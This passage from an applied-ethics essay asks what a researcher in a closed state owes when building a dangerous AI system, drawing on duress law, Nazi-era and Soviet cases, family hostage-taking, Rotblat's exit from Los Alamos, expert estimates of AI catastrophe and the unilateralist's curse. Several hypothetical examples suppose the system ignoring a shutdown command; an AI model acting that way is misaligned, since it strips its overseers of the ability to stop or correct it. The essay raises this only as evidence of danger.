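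Judit can apply the same signs to herself before she begins. She could decide now which tasks she will not do and what would make her take a greater risk, such as an order to connect the system to live military networks. Telling a friend would make it harder to change her mind later without admitting it. But Landau confided in friends, and his words ended up in a KGB file. In the closed state she may have to tell nobody, so only she would know if she broke her own rules.

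## When do threats excuse a scientist who complies?

If Judit's supervisors notice that she is holding back, they can threaten her until she complies. Criminal courts have considered when threats excuse terrible acts, and they have seldom acquitted anyone on this ground. Building a reckless AI system is not an international crime, so Judit would need this defence only if, say, her government used the system to massacre civilians and a prosecutor charged her with helping. But the courts' reasoning is also useful for judging her morally.

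### Two legal definitions of duress

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Its Article 31(1)(d) sets three requirements for duress:

- the accused acted because of a threat of imminent death, or of imminent or continuing serious bodily harm, to herself or someone else;
- she acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat;
- she did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she was trying to avoid.

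The threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond her control. Ambos writes in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility* that the delegates who drafted the article considered including threats to property but decided against it. So a threat to Judit's job or savings would not count, and a threat of prison probably would not either, unless prison meant torture or something similar.

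Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, the test is instead whether somebody used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the accused's situation would have been unable to resist. Lubaale (2025) points out in *The Defence of Duress* that the code does not require the threat to be imminent or the accused to choose the lesser harm. Ambos dislikes the firmness standard because a threat that a healthy adult could withstand may overwhelm someone weak or immature. The code partly allows for this by counting age and health, but not timidity, as part of the accused's situation.

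Suppose an officer tells Judit that his men will cripple her father if the system isn't ready in a year. An American jury could accept her plea of duress under the code. The ICC would probably reject it because the violence is too far off.

### The Einsatzgruppen trial and Germans who refused to shoot

After the Second World War, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot Jews and others behind the eastern front. It held that no law requires an innocent man to give up his life to avoid a crime he condemns. The threat had to be "imminent, real, and inevitable", though it did not have to be as immediate as a loaded pistol at his head. This defense failed if the defendant agreed with the purpose of the order, or if the order was the obvious next step in a program he had known from the start to be illegal. The second exception could deny the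 defense to a researcher who accepted years of smaller abuses and objected only to the final one.

Most of the Germans who shot civilians and prisoners under the Nazis could probably have refused and lived. In 1988 the historian David Kitterman published a study of 85 Germans who had refused to carry out such executions, drawing on postwar investigations of Nazi crimes. By 1995 he had found 135 cases of refusal by individuals or groups, and nobody had died for refusing, according to Deseret News' *Not All Died for Trying to Protect Jews*. The German army passed 50,000 death sentences for other offences, some as minor as stealing mail.

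Refusal could still bring severe punishment. In November 1941 an officer named Klaus Hornig refused to carry out the execution of 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He cited a paragraph of the German military code on illegal orders, and he taught his men that they could refuse too. The army court-martialled him, and he ended up in a concentration camp. An order for his execution was on its way there the day the camp was liberated. The charges included inciting mutiny, so the army probably punished him partly for encouraging others to refuse.

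Kitterman could have missed men whom an officer shot on the spot, since they might have left no record. But defendants in later trials had a strong reason to find such cases. When a British court tried 18 men over the murder of 50 recaptured airmen, the prosecutor asked for any example of a refusal that had led to death or to the punishment of a family. The defence produced none, according to *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997).

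These findings are a limited guide to Judit's case. An army with plenty of willing gunmen had little reason to kill a reluctant one, but Judit may be much harder to replace.

Some of the men who complied may have sincerely but wrongly believed that they would die if they refused. The ICC accepts duress as a defense only if the threat was real. English law accepts a mistaken belief if it was reasonable, and Lubaale wants the ICC to ask what a reasonable person with the accused's experiences would have believed. Her standard seems the fairest as a moral test. A researcher who has seen colleagues disappear is no more to blame for complying if the security service was bluffing this time. Someone who never asked for another assignment, or never tried to learn what happened to those who did, has a weaker excuse, because the belief was convenient for him.

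### Dražen Erdemović

Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, faced a real threat. On 16 July 1995, his unit was told to shoot Muslim men and boys at Branjevo farm, near Pilica in Bosnia. When he refused, he was told that if he felt sorry for the victims, he could line up and die with them. He then complied and killed about 70 people. He later said he had feared more for his wife and nine-month-old son than for himself.

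He confessed and pleaded guilty before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sentenced him to ten years in prison in 1996. The trial judges accepted that duress could be a defence but found that he had not proved it. In October 1997 the appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress can never be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. The majority found no settled international rule and chose a strict one because the laws of war exist to protect the innocent and guide soldiers' conduct.

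Cassese, one of the two dissenters, thought duress could be a defence even to killing if it met four conditions:

- the threat was immediate, and the threatened harm to life or limb was severe and irreparable;
- there was no adequate way to avoid it;
- the crime was not disproportionate to the threat;
- the accused had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

Cassese accepted that killings would rarely meet the third condition. But if other soldiers were certain to shoot the same prisoners, Erdemović's refusal would only have added his own death to theirs. Cassese imagined a driver who unwittingly brings prisoners to their execution and must then shoot one of them or be shot himself. He thought the law should not treat the driver as a criminal for failing to sacrifice his life. The other dissenter, Ninian Stephen, argued similarly that the choice was between the victim dying and both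 the victim and the accused dying.

The case went back to new trial judges because Erdemović had not properly understood his plea. He now pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and in March 1998 the judges sentenced him to five years. They accepted that he had to kill or be killed. Ambos warns against attributing the shorter sentence entirely to duress, since the charge had also changed. Cassese had already objected that a light sentence would not resolve the problem, because any conviction implies that the man should have acted differently.

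### Did he do right, or was he only excused?

Chiesa (2008), in *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality*, argues that both sides on the appeal treated duress as a justification, as if Erdemović were claiming to have chosen the lesser evil. On that view, his plea depends on what the other soldiers would have done if he had refused. If they would have spared the prisoners, he took 70 lives to save one, and his plea fails. If they would have killed the prisoners anyway, refusing would have led to 71 deaths instead of 70, so his plea succeeds.

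If duress is an excuse, the judges have to ask whether they could fairly have expected the defendant to resist. Chiesa thinks the shooting was wrong even though refusing would have saved nobody, but that there is good reason to excuse it because refusing was futile. This fits the earlier example of the SS torturer whose friend would have taken his place. The American Law Institute defended a broad excuse by arguing that the law is hypocritical if it demands courage that the judges could not promise to show themselves. But Chiesa thinks the case for excusing someone weakens as the crime becomes graver.

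The Rome Statute combines duress and necessity, the defence of choosing the lesser evil, in one article. Ambos complains that the article's rule about greater harm belongs to necessity, while its rule about threats fits duress. *Duress* (2015) calls the article a missed opportunity for this reason.

The confusion would matter a good deal to Judit. In the earlier example, the project's expected toll was 1,000 deaths, and her equal share was half a death. Suppose she complied to save her father's life. A court that weighed his life against all 1,000 deaths would reject her plea, but one that weighed it against her share might accept it. She also meets the statute's third requirement if the court reads it literally, because she intends no deaths.

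### Industrialists who pleaded necessity

Judit's position is closer to a factory manager's than to Erdemović's. In three other trials at Nuremberg, industrialists accused of using slave labour said that the Nazi regime had forced them to. In the trial of managers from the arms maker Krupp, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal noted that courts had usually considered the defence of necessity in cases such as shipwrecks, and called its use by industrialists "novel".

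In December 1947, the judges in the trial of steel magnate Friedrich Flick accepted the plea from four of his co-defendants. They rejected it from Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss, who had taken an active part in exploiting Russian prisoners of war. According to *Duress*, the decisive fact was that the two had raised production above the required quota.

The Krupp judges rejected the managers' plea that they had acted under threat in July 1948, finding that they had agreed with the slave labour program. For the plea to succeed, a defendant had to believe honestly that he was in danger, and the harm he feared had to be serious, irreparable and in proportion to what he did. Losing a factory or a post was not enough to justify what the labourers suffered.

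In the trial of managers from the chemical company IG Farben, the judges ruled that a defendant could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order, went beyond what it required or acted on his own initiative. They convicted five defendants over slave labour, including the chemist Carl Krauch, and acquitted the other defendants of that charge.

These rulings suggest a useful test for a research director, which is how much of her work the threat explains. If Judit builds what the ministry specifies, the threat may explain all of it. If she also proposes a better training method that nobody asked for, the threat does not explain the proposal. Holding back such ideas therefore also protects her excuse. The test can be unfair, though, because someone who fears arrest may volunteer ideas to look loyal.

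### When the pressure lasts for years

The ICC has been unsympathetic to people who lived under long-term threat. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted Dominic Ongwen when he was about ten, and he rose to command one of its brigades. The court convicted him in 2021 and sentenced him to 25 years. Nortje and Quénivet explain in *Fertile or futile grounds for excluding criminal responsibility?* that the court rejected a claim of duress based on his coercive surroundings, past and present. It found that he was under no threat of the required kind, partly because of his rank and his chances to escape. It also held that the threatened harm must come "sufficiently soon".

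The court applied the same rule in 2024 to Al Hassan, who had worked for the Islamist police in Timbuktu, Mali. Judge Antoine Mindua dissented, arguing that violence against Al Hassan or his family could have come at any time. Lubaale criticises Mindua for citing no concrete evidence of this, but she also thinks the court's time limit is too strict. The usual reason for such a limit is that a person with time to spare should go to the police. That reason does not apply when the police cannot protect her, and in Judit's case the police are making the threats. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a requirement of immediacy in 2001, and under German legal doctrine a lasting danger qualifies if it could cause harm at any moment.

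Suppose nobody has threatened Judit directly, but two colleagues who objected to the project have vanished. She works on it for six years, and the system may kill people a decade later. The table applies the two definitions to her case.

| Question | Rome Statute | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a threat of the right kind? | Doubtful, unless she can show that the state would have killed or badly hurt her or someone else | Doubtful, since nobody has openly threatened force |
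| Would the harm have come soon enough? | Probably not | No fixed limit, though delay makes a threat easier to resist |
| Did she have to comply? | Only if she had no safe way to leave, hold back or warn someone | Only if a reasonably firm person would have given in |
| Was the harm she caused too great? | She intended none, but a court could still call her response unreasonable | No separate test |
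| Was she at fault for being there? | Yes, if she knowingly accepted the risk | Yes, if she was reckless |

The first two questions are the hardest for Judit. The delay before the system harms anyone doesn't by itself rule out the excuse, because the time limit applies to the harm she fears, not the harm she causes. But the delay makes the third question harder. Erdemović had moments to decide, while Judit has six years to look for a way out and perhaps ten more to warn people. Cassese thought a court should ask whether the accused had confessed at the first opportunity. If Judit reaches safety and says nothing, it will be harder to believe that only fear kept her at work.

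### Should a moral excuse go further?

Courts have reasons to be strict that do not apply to moral judgment. They cannot easily check what somebody feared years ago, and a generous rule might let criminals protect their accomplices from punishment by threatening them. A court must also convict or acquit, even if it can shorten the sentence, while blame comes in degrees. So it seems right to partly excuse Judit for giving in to a lasting fear that no court would accept as a defense, including a fear of prison.

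A moral excuse should still cover only what a scientist does out of fear, as in the industrialists' trials. It should also weaken as her influence and the danger grow. A junior programmer who works for six years because colleagues have vanished may deserve hardly any blame. The project's chief scientist, under the same pressure, deserves more blame if the project would have stalled without her.

### People who joined freely and could not leave

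A volunteer usually has a weaker claim to the defence than a conscript. Cassese would have denied it to Erdemović if he had known, or should have known, when he enlisted that his unit existed to commit crimes, or if he had found out later and failed to leave. The ICC held it against Al Hassan that he had joined as an adult after hearing what the armed groups planned for Timbuktu. English courts ask whether the accused foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, the risk of being coerced with violence. He can lose the defence even if he did not foresee which crime he would have to commit.

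Under these rules, much depends on what Judit could have known and when. If she joined a civilian laboratory that the ministry later took over, she did not bring the threat on herself. If she joined the classified project for a higher salary, knowing that its staff lost their passports and that the security service beat people who tried to resign, she probably loses the defence. In an intermediate case, a researcher learns what the project is for while she can still leave, but waits a year for a promotion and then finds the border closed. Her delay would count against her under Cassese's rule.

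This is too harsh as a moral rule if it means that her later fear counts for nothing. The threat is just as frightening whether or not she was foolish to stay. It seems better to blame her for the risk she took by waiting, and then to judge what she did under threat with that in mind. If the project looked merely wasteful when she chose the promotion, she deserves very little blame. If she had already seen the system ignore a shutdown command, she deserves much more, because she could have left before anyone threatened her.

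## May a researcher put family at risk?

The security service may threaten Judit's young son instead of Judit. The law of duress treats a threat to someone else much like a threat to oneself, but the two differ morally because Judit may give up her own liberty for a cause, but not her son's. If she refuses and he is harmed as a result, her refusal may be both brave and wrong.

People who praise self-sacrifice usually assume that it harms nobody else. In *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, Smilansky (2021) considers only heroes who are morally free to give up their lives, and excludes, for example, a single parent of five young children.

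### Why a child's loss counts differently

To illustrate the difference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with Scheffler's ratio, under which a person may count her own good ten times as heavily as a stranger's. It then supposes that her duty to promote her child's good is five times as strong as her duty to promote a stranger's, so she may count her own good only twice as heavily as her child's (10 ÷ 5). One reason for the stronger duty is that parents usually choose it. The Philosophers' Magazine compares starting a family to joining the US Marines, who take on duties to rescue one another that a passer-by does not have.

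Suppose Judit could spare strangers 60 units of well-being by exposing the project. If she would lose 10 units herself, she may keep quiet, because she may give her own loss ten times the weight of a stranger's, making it 100 against 60. She may also speak, since nothing obliges her to favour herself. Now suppose she would lose nothing but her son would lose 20 units. His loss has five times the weight of a stranger's, which again makes it 100 against 60, but she owes him this extra weight, so she must keep quiet.

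The ratios also oddly imply that she must speak if her son would lose 10 units, although she could keep quiet to spare herself the same loss. His loss counts as only 50, less than the strangers' 60. Few parents would accept that. One answer is that she would suffer with him. If she would lose even 2 units because of his trouble, those count as 20, which brings the total to 70, and she may keep quiet.

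*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?*, a paper on duties to help, goes further and suggests that losing close family may make helping too demanding, however much the helper gains. But it considers only losses to the helper and the person she helps, so harm to Judit's son would matter only as a loss to Judit. She could then choose to accept it, as she can choose to accept prison. That can't be right, because her son has a claim to her protection even if she is willing to bear the grief.

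All these figures are about helping people, so they apply better to exposure than to refusal. A threat to her son, like the earlier threat to her father, may excuse Judit for building the dangerous component and justify her in working on the payroll software. Because she owes her son protection, it would probably even be wrong to put him at risk by refusing the payroll work.

### How states have punished relatives

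After army officers tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, the Nazis arrested their relatives under a policy called *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. Buchenwald Memorial's *Familie Stauffenberg* counts more than 140 people arrested from over 30 families in July and August alone, and describes the practice as illegal even under Nazi law. The Gestapo arrested relatives whether or not they had known about the plot. A state that behaves like this would arrest Judit's partner even if she had tried to protect him by telling him nothing.

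The Nazi regime sent up to 44 children to a home in Bad Sachsa, according to *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* (Loeffel, 2007). Two of them, aged seven and two, were there because their father had deserted from the police. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Our true identity was to be destroyed* describes how officials gave the children new names, often separated siblings and apparently meant to put the youngest up for adoption. In autumn 1944 the Gestapo returned some of the children to their mothers because it no longer needed them to put pressure on their fathers. The authorities planned to move the rest to Buchenwald in April 1945, but an air raid destroyed the railway.

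The regime punished families inconsistently. Loeffel cites an estimate of 180 arrested relatives, but the families of Helmuth James von Moltke, Wilhelm Canaris and Hans Oster were never arrested, although all three men had worked against Hitler. He argues that rumour spread fear much further than the arrests did, and that the regime worried that more arrests would lose it support. But in occupied Eastern Europe, the Germans executed entire families for sheltering Jews, according to Yad Vashem's *Paying the Ultimate Price*.

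So a threat to relatives may be partly bluff. Judit could reasonably take the chance that it is one if only she were in danger, but she has much less right to take that chance when her son could be harmed.

States still pressure the relatives of critics abroad. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington who reported on the camps in Xinjiang, said in 2018 that Chinese authorities had detained more than 20 of her relatives. In 2025 Hong Kong police charged the father of Anna Kwok, a wanted activist living in the United States, with trying to handle her money. If Judit escaped alone, the state could detain or charge her father too.

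### Sakharov's hunger strikes

The Soviet authorities used Andrei Sakharov's family against him during his exile in Gorky by refusing to let Liza Alekseyeva join his stepson Alexei in America. In a 1981 letter printed by The New York Review of Books, Sakharov called her "a hostage to my public activities" and said he felt directly responsible. He refused to do scientific work until the matter was settled. That November he and his wife, Elena Bonner, went on hunger strike, and the authorities let Alekseyeva leave after 17 days, according to sakharov.space's *Gorky Exile*.

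*Sakharov: Years In Exile*, an extract from Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, reports that some fellow dissidents thought he should not risk his life for a family matter. Sakharov considered defending his own children as legitimate as defending other victims of injustice. He could have claimed more, because his activities had brought the trouble on them and so gave him a stronger duty to help than an outsider had.

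He fasted again in 1984 and 1985 so that Bonner could go abroad for heart treatment, and hospital staff force-fed him. He began the 1985 hunger strike against her wishes, and his weight fell from about 175 pounds to 138. That July he promised Mikhail Gorbachev that he would stop making public statements except in exceptional situations.

Bukovsky Archives' *Sakharov and Bonner's illness* (2016) publishes minutes of the Soviet leaders' discussion that August. The head of the KGB thought Sakharov might behave differently without his wife. Gorbachev asked whether they could get Sakharov to declare that he understood he could not go abroad himself. Gorbachev also wanted Bonner's permission to travel to depend on what she would do abroad. She eventually went. Threats to his family had won concessions from Sakharov that exile had not. But he sacrificed his own health and some of his own freedom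 to speak so that she could go, and he had the right to make that sacrifice.

### The case for refusing anyway

If the security service jails Judit's son, the service wrongs him, and it would be unfair to blame her as though she had jailed him herself. Williams's idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself supports this. But it doesn't settle what she owes her son, because protecting a child largely means protecting him from other people. For example, a mother who leaves her son with a man she knows to be violent can't excuse herself by saying that the man, not she, hit him.

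Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer, refused to fight for Hitler, and the Nazis executed him in August 1943. His bishop had told him that judging the war was not the task of a father with a family, according to the counselling service Telefonseelsorge, and Plough's *Franz Jägerstätter a Quiet Martyr* reports that his wife also pleaded with him. In a text quoted by The Holy See (2007), he answered that he could not believe a man was free to offend God "just because one has a wife and children". This is a strong reply to the view that having a family makes it right to take part in a grave wrong. But his daughters survived, so his example doesn't show that he should have refused even if the Gestapo had threatened to kill them.

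Judit's project also endangers other people's children, and her love for her son gives their parents no reason to accept that danger. This supports refusing to build the system more than it supports exposing it, since she has a duty not to endanger any child.

The system could kill her son too, but that risk may be small. In the earlier example, the project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. If they died at random in a country of ten million, his risk would be 1 in 10,000, and her refusal would remove only part of it. That reduction is too small for her to justify a likely prison sentence to him as protection.

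A more worrying objection is that if researchers always put family first, a government could control every researcher who has children. When everyone gives in, the government can rely on threats without ever carrying them out. If many people refuse, it has to punish many families and risk public anger. But one refusal will hardly change its policy, and the first refuser's child may suffer for a benefit that comes only if others follow. The objection is therefore a better reason for researchers to refuse together than for Judit to refuse alone. It is also a reason for her not to promise a government, or let it believe, that she would do anything to protect her son.

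### Parents who hid Jews

In a chapter of Oliner, Oliner and colleagues' *Embracing the Other* (1992), Lawrence Blum discusses people who endangered their own children to save strangers. In one large sample of people who rescued Jews from the Nazis, 84% lived with others and 27% lived with children aged ten or under. Blum compares these rescuers with a parent in a burning building who risks her own life and the lives of two of her children to save somebody else. People would at least disagree about whether to admire her, yet most admire the rescuers without reservation.

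Blum explains this by noting that the rescuers were also resisting persecution and racism, so more was at stake than one life against another. That seems right as an account of why people admire them, but it is less convincing as a defence of the risk to the children, since a six-year-old has as much to lose whether the danger comes from hiding people or from a fire. Blum also acknowledges that people judge the rescuers with hindsight. For Judit, resisting a dangerous project may be a reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't make her son's life less important.

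At least 2,000 people died as a result of rescuing others, and Blum thinks nobody is in a position to condemn Poles who would not take that risk. The philosopher David Jones goes further, according to *Jones, chapter 9*, a UMass Boston course handout. He holds that some bystanders' family responsibilities were stronger than their duty to rescue, so they were justified in not rescuing, rather than merely excused. If he is right, some parents who took the risk may have acted wrongly, even if they did a lot of good.

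### What would the child lose?

Lost income is the easiest harm to justify. Parents often take lower-paid jobs for their own reasons, and a child has a claim to food, a home and care, but not to the highest salary his mother could earn. In the democracy, Judit's refusal would usually harm her son only by reducing her income, so he is rarely a reason for her to build something dangerous. Her father may be a stronger reason if he would go hungry without her money, though she would first have to look for other work and other help for him.

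Lost schooling is harder to make up later. If the ministry would bar her son from university, that could justify her silence about a project she has left, especially if speaking out would achieve little. But it would not justify her building a system that could kill other people.

If Judit goes to prison, her son loses his mother for years, which is worse if no other parent can raise him. It is worse still if the state locks him up or gives him a new name and a new family. In that case, as a bystander, she should not expose the project unless she has strong reason to think that doing so would prevent a much greater harm. If there is a likely threat to his life, a bystander should almost never expose the project, and Judit would have the strongest excuse for building the dangerous component.

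### Who can agree to the risk?

Adults can accept danger for themselves. *Embracing the Other* describes how Wanda Garczyńska, a Polish nun, called a meeting of her community to decide whether to go on hiding Jews, because she did not want to endanger the other sisters. Judit's partner could agree to live on less money or to risk arrest, and her father could tell her to ignore threats against him. But they can agree only to risks they know about, and in the closed state telling them may be dangerous.

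Neither Judit nor her partner can give this consent for their son. Parents accept some risks on a child's behalf, such as driving him to school, but those risks are small or come with benefits for him. Even if both parents agree that he should go to prison for a good cause, their agreement doesn't give them the right to send him there. An older child's opinion should count for something. Bonner's children supported her activism, according to sakharov.space, though Alexei was only 14 when she met Sakharov. A boy of that age can admire what his mother is doing without understanding how it may harm him ten years later.

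### When to keep quiet, wait or do less

Staying anonymous is better when it protects a researcher's child and does little harm to the people in danger. The state can't punish the family of someone it can't identify, as Mayer's anonymous letters from Norway showed. Sagar's demand that leakers identify themselves is therefore too strict for a parent in a closed state.

Waiting can also be a duty. Suppose again that exposure would spare strangers 60 units and take 20 from Judit's son. In three months he will leave for a school abroad, where he would lose only 2. If the strangers would lose 5 units through the delay, she should wait, because waiting saves her son 18 units, which count as 5 × 18 = 90. Once he has gone, exposure would still spare the strangers 55 units, while his loss of 2 would count as 10. She then has to speak unless her own losses are large enough to release her. She could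 not justify the delay if a test that might kill thousands were due next week.

Small steps are often possible sooner. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* describes an "upward curve of risk", in which people might begin by smuggling food into a ghetto and end by hiding someone for years. Judit could begin with partial non-cooperation. But each step could make the next seem natural, until her family faces a risk she would never have accepted at the start. So the limits she sets in advance should cover the risk to her family as well as the work.

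## How strong must the evidence of danger be?

Judit could be wrong about the system. If it is safe, refusing would put her family at risk for nothing, and publishing the plans could harm many other people. So what she should do depends partly on how likely she is to be right.

### Why insiders are often unsure

Secret projects divide knowledge as well as work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only their own job. On a project run like that, Judit could read the plans and never learn that another team had fixed the fault that frightened her. The colleague who tested the shutdown command might not know that the system would control military networks. So the danger could be larger or smaller than either of them thinks.

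Experts on AI in general can't settle the question for the researcher, because their estimates conflict. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has said 10% to 20%, calls all such numbers gut feeling.

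Some of the conflict comes from asking different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A University of Queensland survey (2026) set a much lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts it surveyed thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years if nobody acted. The two groups may therefore disagree less than their numbers suggest.

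Experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence to base such probabilities on.

These estimates concern AI as a whole, not Judit's system, so at most they give her a starting point. People who start from different points can see the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose Judit and a colleague both watch the system ignore a shutdown command. They agree that a dangerous system would do this in 80% of tests and a safe one in 10%, perhaps because the command never reached it. Before the test, Judit thought there was a 10% chance that the system was dangerous. She should now think the chance is

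(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%.

If her colleague began at 1%, the same calculation gives him only about 7%. Neither has made a reasoning mistake, and more tests would bring their estimates closer together.

Experts seem to start with very different views of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

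Colleagues who agree about the danger may still act differently. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But he thought the risk from current models was low, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). So Judit can't infer that her colleagues think the project is safe just because they keep working on it.

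She also shouldn't be more confident because a warning has spread widely. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Fortune editor Nick Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with a very similar 2024 post that had 6.1 million. He observes that people often find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) takes the warnings seriously but notes that outsiders can't check them. The warnings are good evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

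### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

In February 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should make such weapons. Germany invaded Poland that September, while he was working in England. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls deciding that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He reached the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944.

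Rotblat soon doubted that he should be there. When he saw how much effort the bomb required even from the Americans, he thought Germany was very unlikely to build one. He stayed because he "could not be sure" that the Germans would not find a shortcut. In March Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but still stayed.

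Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. A writer who corresponded with him reports in The New York Review of Books that American intelligence officers had found the evidence in Strasbourg, and that Rotblat said he decided to leave because of this news, not Groves's remark.

Rotblat described what happened next in a 1985 article, excerpted as *Rotblat Account*. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed Rotblat's request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project, with Chadwick's permission but in breach of a security rule. The agents had also recorded conversations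 with dates, which Rotblat could easily show they had invented. The chief admitted that the file was worthless.

He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues. They agreed Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

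Because he kept silent, his colleagues could not consider his reason for leaving, though it might not have persuaded many of them. Several, like him, had joined because they feared a German bomb. They told him, before he left or long afterwards, that they had stayed to see whether their calculations were right, to save American lives in the war with Japan, or to protect their careers.

Rotblat's evidence concerned the reason for building the bomb rather than its danger. He had known since 1939 that it would be a terrible weapon, and that danger did not increase between January and December 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he says that he worked on it only because he feared the Germans, so once that fear had gone, he had no justification left.

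A researcher may find it easier to show that a project has lost its purpose than to show that it will cause a disaster. Suppose Judit's managers admit that the system is dangerous but say they must build it before a rival does. If she learns that the rival has given up, she can refuse without estimating how likely the system is to escape control.

Rotblat asked for much less evidence when he joined than when he left. The Allied scientists didn't know that Germany had given up on a bomb in 1942, and they had reason to worry that Hitler would get one first. But a researcher who will stop only when she is certain that no rival exists may never stop, particularly if her government controls what she hears about it.

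### How sure she must be before each act

How confident Judit needs to be depends on what would happen if she acted and was wrong. If she declines the post, the project can hire someone else, and she may be able to change her mind later. But if she publishes the plans, nobody can make them secret again.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, G what other people gain from her act if it is, and L what they lose if it isn't. On average, the act does more good than harm if

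p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (G + L).

The table applies this to three acts, using invented units of well-being.

| Act | Gain to others if she is right (G) | Loss to others if she is wrong (L) | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining the post | 20 | 1 | 1 ÷ 21, or about 5% |
| Reporting to an inspector with clearance | 100 | 5 | 5 ÷ 105, or about 5% |
| Publishing the plans | 300 | 200 | 200 ÷ 500, or 40% |

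Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the program is dangerous. Declining then does others 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units of good on average. Publishing does them 0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 200 = −150 units, a large harm on average, even though it would do much more good than declining if the program were dangerous. She should decline and report, but not publish.

The calculation leaves out her own losses because it tests only whether other people would be better off. Those losses matter at the next step, when she asks whether she has to bear them. In the closed state, a 10% chance of danger could be enough to make her refusal good for others without obliging her to go to prison for it.

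She also needs a different kind of evidence to publish. She only has to satisfy herself to decline, but De George thinks nobody has a duty to go public without evidence that would convince an impartial observer. She arguably needs even less evidence to decline than the table suggests, because people who want to impose a risk on others should have to show that it is acceptable. If her managers can't explain why the system ignored a shutdown command, that seems reason enough not to work on it.

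Since the researcher's probabilities are mostly guesses, the formula is more useful for ruling acts out than for choosing between close alternatives. If publishing requires a 40% probability of danger and she can't honestly put it above 15%, she can rule out publishing without a more precise figure. The formula is least reliable when billions of lives are at stake, because it would then justify almost anything on even a tiny probability.

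### When any one of many insiders can publish

The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly decide to publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When anyone in a group can act alone, the person most in favor of acting decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased, because they can still make errors of judgment.

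Suppose 100 insiders know about Judit's project, and publishing the plans would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is worthwhile, and publishes if they do. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 99%.

Colleagues read the same memos and talk to one another, so their errors are seldom independent. If the 100 insiders formed ten groups whose members always thought alike, the chance that at least one insider would make the mistake would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. That is still eight times the 5% chance for a single insider.

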